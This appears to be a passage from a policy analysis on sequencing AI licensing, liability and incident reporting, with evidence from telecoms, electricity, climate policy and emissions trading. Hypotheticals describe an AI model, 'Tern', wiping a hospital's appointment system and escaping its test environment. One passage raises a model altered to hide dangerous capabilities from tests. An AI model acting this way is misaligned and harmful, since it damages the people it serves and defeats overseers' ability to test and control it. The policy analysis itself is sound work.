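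A legislature can therefore start licensing with little incident data by putting the burden of proof on the applicant. But the office will then probably refuse some safe models, and small companies will find it harder to apply. Guha and colleagues warn that an expensive approval process protects incumbents, and cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological product to market at $1.1 billion.

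Finally, the office has to monitor Tern after release. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly. Requiring a new licence for every update would delay urgent security fixes, but never requiring one would soon leave the licence out of date. The FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has begun to explore plans that let a manufacturer make limited changes under the original approval. Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods suit frontier models, which have far more uses than a medical device.

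Whatever the rule on updates, the office can't know when to suspend a licence unless it hears about failures and knows which model failed. Guha and colleagues explain that without a registry, a regulator may be unable to tell whether two reports concern the same system, or whether anyone still uses it. Licensing depends on reporting most heavily at this step, but the reports don't need to start until Tern goes on sale.

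Guha and colleagues put the reporting of adverse events (incidents) first among their four recommendations. They argue that a reporting system needs little technical or institutional capacity, but their own evidence makes this doubtful. The sponsors of American clinical trials must post their results in a federal database, yet almost 55% of the trials sampled in one study had broken the reporting rules. Officials could impose penalties of thousands of dollars a day for late reports but had avoided punishing anyone. Reporting therefore needs enforcement staff too, though fewer than licensing does.

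### Shavell's four conditions

Liability needs no approval in advance, so it may seem to depend less on reporting than licensing does. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four conditions that determine whether lawsuits after a harm or rules set beforehand control a risk better.

**Relative knowledge.** If companies know more about a risk than officials do, liability has an advantage, because the companies choose their own precautions and pay if they choose badly. Northmoor knows how it trained Tern, what the tests found and who the customers are. Reporting gives officials some of this knowledge, which strengthens the case for regulation. But Northmoor may not know much about the risk either. Ball writes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make a company guard against a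 danger it can't foresee.

A company can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. If a model could cause more harm than that, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to deter the company adequately, which strengthens the case for regulation. Reporting doesn't change how much a company can pay.

**The chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not sue if each has lost little or can't trace the cause. Suppose Tern writes the same security flaw into thousands of programs. A business that later loses data because of the flaw may never connect the loss to Tern. This risk also favours regulation, but an incident database can reduce it by grouping similar cases.

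**Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money only after harm, but they are expensive. Several older estimates found that the American liability system cost a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims received. A regulator costs money every year, even when every company is careful. Supervising frontier developers should be fairly cheap because there are few of them. It would cost far more if the criteria also covered smaller models, since Guha and colleagues counted over 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them.

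Two of these conditions can be written as a formula. Suppose a precaution costs *x* and lowers the probability of a harm *H* by *d*. It is worth taking if *dH* > *x*. A company with assets *A*, which expects victims to sue and win with probability *q*, will take it for financial reasons only if

*q* × *d* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*) > *x*

Better records can give a company reason to take precautions against an accident it could pay for, but they may not be enough when the damages would exceed its assets. Suppose a company, Northmoor, has assets of $30 billion, and a precaution would halve the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the accident would cost $10 billion and the precaution costs $20 million, the precaution prevents $50 million in expected harm. If victims win only 30% of the time, Northmoor saves just $15 million in expected damages and doesn't take the precaution. If better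 records raise their chances to 60%, it saves $30 million and does. If the accident would instead cost $100 billion and the precaution $200 million, the precaution would prevent $500 million in expected harm. But Northmoor can't lose more than $30 billion, so even if victims were certain to win, it would save only $150 million and still wouldn't take the precaution.

Regulation also has a weakness when the regulator doesn't know how risky each company is, because a single standard will be too lax for some and too strict for others. Shavell (1983) models this situation in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* and finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can set a minimum, and liability gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to exceed it. The model supports having both tools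 eventually, but it has no stages, so it can't show which to introduce first.

### A patient's lawsuit

In the earlier example, a hospital let Tern manage its servers and Tern wiped the appointment system. Suppose this delays a patient's cancer treatment by two months, and the patient sues Northmoor for negligence. The patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

Duty is mainly a legal question. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury generally owe others reasonable care, and that duty would probably cover the patient. The hospital might have more trouble recovering lost income, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. An incident database would make little difference to either claim.

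Breach means that Northmoor failed to take reasonable care, and the court needs something to compare its conduct with. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards can already provide that comparison. It relies on a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. If common practice doesn't excuse carelessness, Northmoor can't defend itself by showing that other AI developers are equally careless.

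Kierans and colleagues also argue that many developers may already be in breach. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests having a plan to halt any generative AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, and many companies did not appear to have one. Their argument is a stretch, because NIST leaves companies free to apply its framework as they see fit. A court could treat the guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but wouldn't have to. The safety frameworks that California makes large developers publish are probably better evidence, because the patient's lawyers can compare what Northmoor promised with what it did.

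Records matter most for causation. The patient has to show that the injury would not have happened if Northmoor had been careful. But the hospital might have given Tern too much access, a contractor might have typed a bad instruction, or an update the night before might have changed Tern's behaviour. To identify the cause, a court would need a log of Tern's commands, the instructions it received, the version in use and that version's test results. Kierans and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine, where plaintiffs struggle to show whether a doctor or an AI system made the mistake, even though the doctor reviewed the system's advice.

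Liability therefore depends on records, but a duty to keep records is different from a duty to report to the government. The patient couldn't prove much with the short incident reports that New York requires. A legislature could require developers and their customers to keep logs, and let courts order their disclosure, without building a database.

Courts can also make up for missing records with rules of evidence. The European Union's AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025, would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a provider refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the provider's duty of care unless the provider proved otherwise. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, contains similar rules. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the developer's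 documents go to officials, and Kierans and colleagues find it unclear whether injured people could obtain them.

The patient can prove damages from medical records, without any help from an AI registry.

### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, as they already treat blasting with explosives. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove breach, and developers would have to pay for the kinds of harm that make such systems dangerous, however careful they had been.

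Weil's reason is that courts deciding negligence cases consider particular precautions the developer could have taken, and rarely whether it should have built the system at all when nobody knew how to make it safe. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would know to demand. Because the court doesn't need a standard of care, strict liability also avoids the objection in Ball's 2024 essay that nobody can write the equivalent of a brake standard for AI.

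Strict liability therefore depends less on reporting than negligence does. The patient would still have to prove that Tern caused the injury, so the logs would matter as much as before. Courts might also decline to apply strict liability, which American law generally reserves for activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care and that are not in common use. Incident reports could help a court decide whether frontier AI is that dangerous, but a legislature could impose strict liability without waiting for the reports.

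The limit on what a company can pay also remains. Weil proposes requiring insurance and allowing punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident from the same cause, after which the victims can sue. For the company to face that $100 million when it decides whether to release the model, the court would have to add $10 billion to the damages after the smaller accident.

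The court needs evidence for those probabilities. If a catastrophe is ten times less likely than the court thinks, the right figure is $1 billion, and if it is ten times more likely, the right figure is $100 billion. Near-miss reports could improve estimates of how often smaller accidents happen, but they reveal much less about the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Weil's proposal therefore requires less evidence about fault but more about the size of the risk. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

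### Information that binding rules produce

Binding rules can also reveal facts that a reporting system has missed. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. The tobacco companies' files became public this way.

A case against General Motors is a closer test, because the government already had a reporting system. After Brooke Melton died in a car crash in Georgia in 2010, her family's lawyers discovered that General Motors had changed the design of a faulty ignition switch without changing the part number, which made the fault hard to trace. Federal regulators had been receiving manufacturers' reports of deaths and injuries for years, and had twice decided against a formal investigation of the cars. General Motors began a recall in 2014 that eventually covered about 2.6 million vehicles, and its compensation fund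 accepted 124 death claims. The lawsuit exposed a defect that the reporting system had not, but only after people had died. The family's first settlement was confidential, as many are, so lawsuits are an unreliable way to inform the public.

Licensing produces information earlier, because the applicant must supply test results before release, but the applicant also has a strong interest in which results the office sees. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their tests in advance, as is done in clinical trials, along with the data and measures they intend to use. Northmoor would then find it harder to run ten tests of Tern and submit only the best three. Registration can improve honesty, and they cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after it became compulsory. They also warn, however, that a developer could subtly alter a model so that it scores low on a test of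 dangerous capabilities but still has them.

Licensing can reduce other kinds of information. Much of what the public knows about large models comes from outside researchers and from models that anyone can download. If a licence made such models too expensive to release, the office would receive Northmoor's test results but lose many of the people who might have found mistakes in those results.

### When companies fear their own reports

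Liability can discourage the candour that reporting depends on. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against writing down a product's dangers, and that advice applies to incident reports too. Northmoor's lawyers might advise it to write little about Tern's escape from its test environment, or to argue that the event didn't meet the legal definition of an incident.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records reduce a careful company's legal risk because they prove that it took care. That is plausible for a company that acts on what it finds, but one that ignored its engineers' warnings would be better off without the records. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to miss the cases that officials most need to see. Under strict liability, claimants can win compensation without proving carelessness, so an honest report harms the company less, although it could still support punitive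 damages or help to prove causation.

Lawmakers can protect reports in several ways. A use limit stops an authority or a court from using the report as evidence, but still lets them rely on other evidence of the same facts. Confidentiality hides the report or the reporter's identity. A safe harbour reduces or removes a penalty. If a use limit covered Northmoor's report on the wiped appointment system, the patient couldn't show the report to a jury but could still demand Tern's logs. If a safe harbour covered the whole event, the patient might get no compensation.

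### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation combines all three protections. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

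The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file them. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the reporter, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. They then remove identifying details and send the reporter back the strip with their name on it, stamped with the date.

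FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. The FAA can still pursue a violation it discovers another way. If it does, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can show the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The finding of a violation still stays on the pilot's record.

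NASA has received about two million reports since 1976 and now receives around 100,000 in a typical year. The volume suggests that people trust the system, though it doesn't show how many of them would have reported without the protection. It is also a poor measure of how common any hazard is, because people choose whether to report, the penalty waiver gives them a reason to report violations in particular, and NASA doesn't verify most of what they write. After the analysts remove the names, nobody can ask the reporter further questions.

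AI companies would be harder to protect in the same way. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of the model's abilities might be enough to identify Northmoor. The aviation scheme also protects people from the FAA's penalties but not from private lawsuits, which are a large part of what an AI company fears. A similar scheme might work better for AI companies' employees than for the companies themselves.

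The aviation scheme also depends on a binding rule. Pilots value the waiver because the FAA can take away their licences. The federal government began licensing pilots in the 1920s, about fifty years before NASA received its first report. An AI regulator with no power to punish couldn't offer a similar waiver. Aviation therefore fits poorly with the case for putting all reporting before all binding rules. But its order wasn't necessarily the best, since an earlier reporting system might have prevented the crash near Dulles.

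### What immunity costs

The main objection to such protections is that they weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, Northmoor took a $20 million precaution when victims had a 60% chance of winning. If immunity cut that chance to 30%, Northmoor would drop the precaution, and society would lose a net $30 million. The extra reports would have to be worth at least that much. Narrow protections are less likely to weaken deterrence. The aviation scheme excludes accidents and deliberate violations. An AI scheme could similarly protect reports of near misses while still letting injured victims sue and demand the underlying logs.

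Two proposals for AI would limit liability more. Ball would let developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified companies would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return victims couldn't sue them under tort law for harm done by customers who misuse their models. Kierans and colleagues would cap the liability of certified developers, following the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the harm itself. In the formula above, a cap has the same effect as reducing the company's assets, so certification would have to ensure that the company takes the precautions it no longer has a financial reason to take.

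Both offers attract companies only if liability is a real threat. If lawmakers gave the protection before building competent certifiers, they would remove one source of pressure before its replacement worked. They would also lose some of the documents that lawsuits uncover, unless the certifiers could demand the same ones.

### Which parts depend on which

In the table, a dependency is strict if the step can't work without the input, helpful if the step works better with it, and absent if the input makes little or no difference.

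| Step | Input | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | | |
| Finding who must apply before release | Compute reports or a registry | Helpful |
| Finding who must apply before training | Compute reports | Strict |
| Setting a standard for ordinary failures | Incident data | Helpful |
| Setting a standard for unprecedented harm | Incident data | Absent |
| Testing the model | Any reporting system | Absent |
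| Justifying a refusal | Incident data | Helpful, especially if the regulator bears the burden of proof |
| Monitoring after release | Incident reports linked to a registered model | Strict, but only from the day of release |
| **Liability** | | |
| Duty | Any reporting system | Absent |
| Breach, under negligence | Published safety frameworks and incident data | Helpful |
| Breach, under strict liability | Any reporting system | Absent, because the victim need not prove it |
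| Causation | Logs kept by developers and customers | Strict, unless the law presumes causation |
| Causation | Incident reports filed with the government | Helpful |
| Ordinary damages | Any reporting system | Absent |
| Punitive damages for catastrophic risk | Near-miss data | Helpful |
| **Reporting** | | |
| Making companies file | Enforceable penalties | Strict for mandatory reporting, absent for voluntary reporting |
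| Offering a safe harbour | An existing penalty or liability to waive | Strict |
| Obtaining test results before release | A licence requirement | Helpful |
| Finding what companies left out | Lawsuits with access to documents | Helpful |

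## Statistical studies of reform order in telecoms, electricity and climate policy

Too few countries have AI laws for a statistical test of whether their order matters, but telecoms and electricity offer more cases. From the 1980s onwards, many governments sold their telephone and power companies, opened the markets to competitors and set up regulators, in different orders. In climate policy, governments likewise adopted subsidies, standards and carbon prices in different years. Economists have used these differences to ask whether the order changed the results.

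### Selling telephone companies

*Telecommunications Reform and Performance*, by Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda, reports that before the 1990s the typical telephone company was a state monopoly that often regulated itself. Selling such a company without other reforms creates a private monopoly. In the early 1990s, many Western advisers nevertheless urged Eastern European governments to sell quickly, assuming that market institutions would develop once companies had private owners.

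*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (Wallsten, 1999) covers 30 African and Latin American countries. Competition seemed to bring the most benefit, while privatisation without regulatory reform could leave consumers worse off. The finding concerns which reforms should be combined, and does not settle their order.

Wallsten (2002), in *Does sequencing matter*, studied the order of telecoms reforms in 197 countries from 1985 to 1999. Countries that set up a separate regulator before privatising had more telecoms investment, fixed lines and mobile phones than countries that did not, and investors paid more for their telephone companies. Wallsten's explanation is that buyers demand a higher return when they don't know what the rules will be. For example, a buyer who expects $100 million a year indefinitely and wants a 10% return will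 pay $1 billion. If unclear rules make the buyer want 12.5%, the price falls to $800 million.

The sale prices are useful evidence because buyers were risking their own money. But the prices reflect what was good for investors, which may not have been good for callers. A buyer would also pay more for a monopoly if it expected lenient regulation.

In another telecoms study, Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran found in 2002 that countries which introduced competition and privatisation at the same time later had more main lines per person than countries which privatised first. This is evidence against delaying competition, but it doesn't show that competition had to come before privatisation.

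### Power stations in 25 countries

The most detailed results on reform order come from *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* (Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick, 2004), which uses data from 1985 to 2001 on 25 developing countries that had privatised at least some electricity generation. Its main variable switches on in the year of privatisation if the country already had a regulator outside a ministry's direct control. A similar variable marks countries that introduced competition before privatising.

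They used a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each country with itself at other times. This removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as geography, while year effects remove trends that all the countries shared. The model also adjusts for income per head and an index of economic freedom. For output and capacity, it adjusts for urbanisation and industry's share of the economy as well.

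The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each figure is the estimated percentage by which an outcome was higher or lower in the years after privatisation if the other reform had come first than if it had not.

| Outcome | Regulator before privatisation | Competition before privatisation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated per person | +6.4%, significant at 5% | +6.0%, significant at 10% |
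| Generating capacity per person | +4.5%, significant at 5% | +4.7%, significant at 10% |
| Output per unit of capacity | +4.1%, not significant | +5.0%, significant at 10% |
| Output per employee | −18%, not significant | −18%, not significant |

A result is significant at 5% if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. Significance at 10% is a weaker standard. The regulator's effect on output per unit of capacity became significant when the analysis allowed for a one-year delay. The labour figures are inconclusive, partly because some of the source yearbooks counted water workers together with electricity workers.

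Even the best of these estimates is imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1% to 12% for the effect of a regulator on output, and 0.3% to 9% for its effect on capacity. Having a regulator, privatising or introducing competition had no detectable effect on its own.

The study also has few regulator-first cases. Of its 25 countries, only eight clearly created a regulator in an earlier year than they privatised, according to the dates that Zhang and colleagues list. Seven are in Latin America and the eighth is South Africa. The regulator-first variable equals one in 13% of the country-years, and Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia and Peru account for about four-fifths of those. Argentina and Peru were also recovering from hyperinflation in the early 1990s, so their power sectors might have grown strongly whatever order they had chosen. Adjusting for income per head only partly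 corrects for this.

The study also cannot easily separate the effect of the regulator from that of competition. The two sequence variables have a correlation of 0.74, and only two countries introduced a regulator, then competition and then privatisation. Effects attributed to the regulator may be due to competition, or the reverse.

In the eight countries that created the regulator first, it preceded privatisation by one to six years, with a median of two and a half. The gap was only a year in Argentina and Bolivia. These results therefore concern fairly short gaps between the two reforms.

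### Higher call prices in the Middle East and North Africa

A regulator created early may still fail to serve the public. Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance*, examined 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010. They found that countries that created a regulator before privatising the national operator had more fixed lines but higher prices for fixed-line calls.

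They tried to account for circumstances that might influence both a country's reforms and its telephone service. They first predicted each country's reforms from how democratic it was, its legal tradition, its income from natural resources and its year of independence. Then they estimated how the predicted reforms affected telephone service. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if those four features affect telephone service solely through the reforms. That is doubtful for natural resources, because an oil-rich government can pay for a telephone network without reforming. They did adjust for income per head and population density.

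The result for fixed lines is significant only at the 10% level, and its size is hard to believe. Taken literally, the coefficient means that creating the regulator first multiplied fixed lines per person by about 200. Adding the separate estimates for regulation and privatisation brings the increase down to about sevenfold, which is still hard to believe in a region that averaged 13 lines per 100 people. The ordinary regression gives a more plausible result, in which privatisation alone cut fixed lines by almost half and creating a regulator beforehand cancelled the fall. That would mean the regulator prevented a loss of lines but did not expand the network.

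The price result also calls for caution. In the instrumented estimates, creating a regulator before privatising was associated with significantly higher prices for three-minute local calls, but not for the monthly subscription or for a basket combining the two. In the ordinary regressions, none of the price effects was significant. Only four countries in the sample privatised first: Sudan, which is large and poor, and Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are small and rich.

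Cambini and colleagues suggest two reasons for higher prices. The first is that state-owned operators had often held the price of local calls below cost, and reform ended the subsidy. The second is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Cambini and colleagues infer capture from the results and don't measure it, but their account of how it could happen is persuasive. A regulator without enough money or technical staff may have to rely on what the operators tell it, and political authorities often appointed the operators' leaders.

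They also tested whether having a regulator before competition began helped. It was associated with fewer lines and higher call prices in the fixed-line market, and made no detectable difference in the mobile market. In their later summary, *Do reform sequences affect the telecommunications sector*, Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli nevertheless describe an early regulator as essential to successful liberalisation, especially for mobile phones. The 2017 estimates don't support such a strong conclusion.

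### How many countries followed the recommended order

The World Bank and other donors used to recommend a standard order for electricity reform, which *Rethinking Power Sector Reform in the Developing World* (Foster and Rana, 2020) sets out. A government would create a regulator, split the national utility into separate companies, bring private companies into distribution and then into generation, and finally open a wholesale market. The regulator came first so that everyone would know the rules before ownership changed.

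Most developing countries did not follow the standard order. Only 34% created a regulator before bringing private companies into electricity generation or distribution, while 52% brought in private companies first. As of 2015, 13% had private companies in the sector but still no regulator. Twice as many countries started with private companies in generation as in distribution, although the standard order put distribution first because distributors collect the money from customers. Foster and Rana think generation was politically easier because it involves fewer jobs and no direct dealings with households.

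In 13% of the countries, a regulator oversaw a single state-owned utility. When both report to the same ministry, the regulator struggles to exercise authority. Creating the regulator early achieved little in these countries because the government had not made it independent.

Some countries departed from the recommended model and still did well. Foster and Rana report that only about a dozen developing countries ever implemented it in full. The best performers included some that adopted all the market reforms and others that kept a larger role for the state. This weakens any claim that one order is necessary, but it doesn't show that order is irrelevant, since a country can succeed despite a poor sequence.

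Privatisations have been reversed both in places that created a regulator first and in places that did not. Foster and Rana name the Dominican Republic, Senegal and the Indian state of Odisha as places that reversed privatisations. According to Zhang and colleagues' dates, neither the Dominican Republic nor Senegal had a regulator before the year it privatised generation. Odisha created its electricity regulator in 1996, about three years before it sold its distribution companies, but its privatisation still failed.

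The World Bank review also makes it harder to distinguish introducing reforms in sequence from introducing them together. Colombia and Peru, which account for much of the regulator-first evidence in Zhang and colleagues' study, were among the three boldest reformers of the 15 countries that Foster and Rana followed closely. Each carried out as much as 70% of the standard package within three years. Their regulators came first, but only by about two years, and as part of a government programme already under way.

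### Why carbon prices came late

A carbon price, which can be a tax or a system of tradable permits, makes companies pay for the greenhouse gases they emit. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examines when the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters adopted one. Every country that introduced a national carbon price had first adopted almost every other type of climate policy. In any given year, the countries that adopted a price already had more climate policies than those that did not. Countries with more policies in place also tended to set a higher price.

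Meckling, Sterner and Wagner had offered an explanation five years earlier in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), arguing that early policies make later ones possible in two ways. Subsidies and mandates create companies that profit from clean energy, and those companies then lobby for stricter climate policy. The same policies also enlarge the market for clean technology and make it cheaper, so a later carbon price costs voters and industry less. Germany, for instance, guaranteed generous prices for wind and solar power from 2000, five years before the European Union began emissions trading.

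This resembles Dewatripont and Roland's argument that a good order of reforms creates groups that support later reforms. Meckling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may earn more from subsidies than they need, and that governments may become tied to technologies that turn out to be poor choices.

But the same pattern would appear if politicians put off unpopular policies. Subsidies give visible benefits to particular companies, while a carbon price raises bills. A government that wanted to look active could adopt easy measures for twenty years and turn to carbon pricing only when it had run out of alternatives. In that case, the early policies might have delayed carbon pricing by making it seem less urgent.

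The link between more policies and a higher carbon price fits Meckling and colleagues' mechanism better than it fits mere postponement. But the link could have a common cause, since voters who care about the climate push for both. Linsenmeier and colleagues also found that recent adopters had fewer other policies in place when they introduced carbon prices. A long series of earlier measures is therefore not a fixed requirement. Later countries may need fewer because they can copy the pioneers and buy technology that is already cheap.

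A government can't learn from these studies how long to wait. A study of when countries adopted carbon prices can't show how much those countries would have emitted if they had adopted the prices ten years earlier.

### Whether good order causes good results

All these studies face a selection problem, because governments chose their own sequences. Wallsten recognised that a government might rush to sell a telephone company because the company was failing, while a government with a healthier company would have time to create a regulator first. The regulator-first countries would then do better because they had started with better companies. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about power stations and accept that their method may not remove the problem.

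Selection bias can also make the effect of reform order look smaller than it is. Gupta, Ham and Svejnar found that the Czech Republic privatised its more profitable firms first, which is consistent with a government that wanted revenue and public goodwill. They conclude that selection affects many studies of how privatisation changes a firm's performance. If governments elsewhere also sold their best utilities early and without a regulator, the telecoms and electricity studies would understate the value of having a regulator first.

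Selection alone could produce a gap about the size of Zhang and colleagues' main result. Suppose that after privatisation electricity output rises by 10% in well-run states and not at all in badly run ones, regardless of the order of reform. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of each, and that 80% of the well-run states create a regulator first but only 20% of the badly run ones do. Output then rises by an average of 8% in the regulator-first group and 2% in the other, a gap of six percentage points.

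Fixed effects would not remove that gap, because they remove only differences that are constant over time, and here the well-run states pull ahead only after privatisation. A better test would need the order of reforms to depend on something unrelated to how well a country was run, such as a court case that delayed a sale until the regulator had opened. Cambini and colleagues tried to do this with instrumental variables, but their implausibly large estimates suggest that it didn't work well.

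### What carries over to frontier AI

Even if the estimates are right, privatisation is a poor analogy for licensing. A government that privatises a company gives up direct control, and a regulator restores some of it. Licensing AI models adds control over companies that have always been private, so it is more like creating the telecoms regulator than privatising the operator afterwards.

Frontier AI resembles the 13% of countries in the World Bank review that had private electricity companies and no regulator, in that private activity has started before a regulator is in place. If the telecoms and electricity results carry over to AI at all, they favour creating a capable regulator soon over watching the market for several years first.

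These studies also provide very little evidence about reporting alone, because the regulators in them did more than collect data. Cambini and colleagues recommend that, before competition begins, a telecoms regulator set rules on licensing conditions, technical standards and the terms on which rivals connect to the network. Most of these would count as binding rules in the debate over AI. None of the studies compares a regulator that could only gather information with one that could also give orders, which is the comparison the dispute over AI depends on.

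A 1995 study by Galal and Nauriyal touches on information. It compared telecoms reform in seven developing countries and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found that performance improved more in countries that had solved three regulatory problems: giving companies the right incentives, obtaining information from them, and committing the government to its own rules. Information is therefore one of several things a regulator needs, and seven countries are too few to show which must come first.

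These studies also measure investment, telephone lines and electricity, which developing countries wanted more of, whereas an AI regulator's purpose is to prevent harm. A rule that reassured investors might do nothing for safety, or might speed up the development of dangerous models. Wallsten's result about sale prices could still matter politically, because it suggests that clear rules can be valuable to the companies that have to follow them.

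Another limit is that the electricity and telecoms studies date a regulator from the year it was created, whether or not it had competent staff or was independent in practice. They therefore can't test whether a working reporting system must exist before binding rules begin. The Middle Eastern results give some reason to think it matters whether a regulator can do its job when the rules begin, since an AI office that receives filings but can't test a model itself would depend on developers much as those regulators may have depended on telephone companies.

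Climate policy offers even less support for starting with reporting. The early steps in Meckling and colleagues' sequence were subsidies and mandates, which changed what companies did and created industries that supported more such policies. A duty to report training runs doesn't make safety measures cheaper. It might turn auditors into supporters of further rules, but they would have far less political influence than the wind and solar industries.

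The evidence moderately supports having a regulator with staff and legal powers in place before a major change that depends on it. For licensing, that would mean opening the office, hiring examiners and settling its procedures a year or more before the first developer has to apply. Congress or a state legislature could require this in the statute that creates the licence. Reporting duties could start during that interval and give the new office information to use, but these studies do not show that the office should oversee only reporting, or that the licence should wait until reports have accumulated.

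## Case histories from drugs, chemicals, emissions trading and medical devices

The telecoms and electricity studies could not distinguish regulators that only gathered information from those that could also give orders. Histories of single laws sometimes can, because we can check which powers an agency had and when its data arrived. But people mostly write about laws that failed badly or worked unusually well, so these cases can show how a sequence of reforms goes wrong but not how often that happens.

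### Carbon permits in the European Union

Under emissions trading, a government caps total emissions and issues permits that add up to the cap. Companies must hand in one permit for every tonne they emit, and can sell any spare permits. The cap has no effect unless it is lower than what companies would have emitted without it, so the government needs a rough estimate of that amount.

When the EU passed the law that created its carbon market in 2003, most European governments did not know how much carbon dioxide individual plants emitted. The law required them to give permits to each plant, but they had only national totals, which were reasonably accurate and came from statistics on overall energy use. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, call the lack of plant-level data perhaps the biggest problem that nearly all member states faced. Germany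 and Sweden, which had long regulated energy and pollution, struggled as much as Spain and Italy. Where countries had older figures for individual plants, these could differ from the new ones by as much as 20%. Only Denmark had no serious trouble, because it already ran its own carbon trading scheme.

Many governments also lacked the legal power to demand the data, so they asked companies to provide it voluntarily. Companies cooperated because a plant with no data would get no permits, but they could expect more permits if they reported higher past emissions. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, warn against exaggerating this bias, because officials compared the figures with other records and companies had reason to object if a rival inflated its claim. But officials had very little time to check the figures.

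The EU formally issued the law in October 2003, and trading began on 1 January 2005. *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) reports that only five countries met the deadline for submitting their plans to distribute permits. On the opening day, only Denmark had a working registry to record who held permits. Poland's registry opened about a year and a half later.

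Analysts had expected a permit to cost between €8 and €12, but the price passed €20 within months. In April 2006 several governments published the first verified emissions, which were much lower than traders had assumed, and the price fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days. The full figures showed that plants had emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their permits allowed, a surplus of some 80 million tonnes. Lithuania had issued about twice as many permits as its plants needed, while British plants emitted 18% more than their permits covered. By March 2007 permits for the first period were worth almost nothing.

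Bad data explain only part of this collapse. The trial aimed to cut emissions by 1–2%, while weather and economic growth can move them by 5–10%. Suppose a government correctly expects emissions of 2,000 million tonnes in a normal year and sets a cap 2% lower, at 1,960 million. If a mild winter then reduces emissions by 5%, to 1,900 million, 60 million permits will be left over even though every plant reported honestly.

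Companies also could not save unused permits for the second period, which began in 2008, so any surplus at the end of 2007 was worthless. The April 2006 figures lowered the price of permits for both periods, but second-period permits then stayed near €20 while first-period permits fell to zero. The April fall was therefore a response to new information, and the later fall to zero depended on the ban on saving permits. Some of the surplus arose because the scheme succeeded in cutting emissions. Ellerman and Joskow cite an estimate that suggests cuts of 50–100 million tonnes in each of the first two years.

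The binding rule then produced the data it had lacked. Buchner and colleagues report that the need to hand out permits greatly improved figures on emissions and energy use. The European Commission used the verified emissions for 2005 to set the next caps, about 6% below that year's level. Ellerman and Joskow conclude that the trial performed surprisingly well, considering that the EU had meant it as a rehearsal. That verdict is fair for a scheme with a fixed end date and a small target, but such a rehearsal would be harder to defend if three years with a weak limit could have caused irreversible harm.

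### Sulphur permits in the United States

The American Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in November 1990, applied the same idea to sulphur dioxide from power plants. The limits began in 1995 for the 263 dirtiest generating units and in 2000 for about 3,200 (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012). The same statute required plants to measure their emissions continuously or by an equally reliable method. The dirtiest plants had to have monitors running by November 1993, over a year before their limits began, and most others by January 1995, five years before theirs. The Environmental Protection Agency's first rules for the programme date from January 1993 (EPA, *Acid Rain Program*, 1995).

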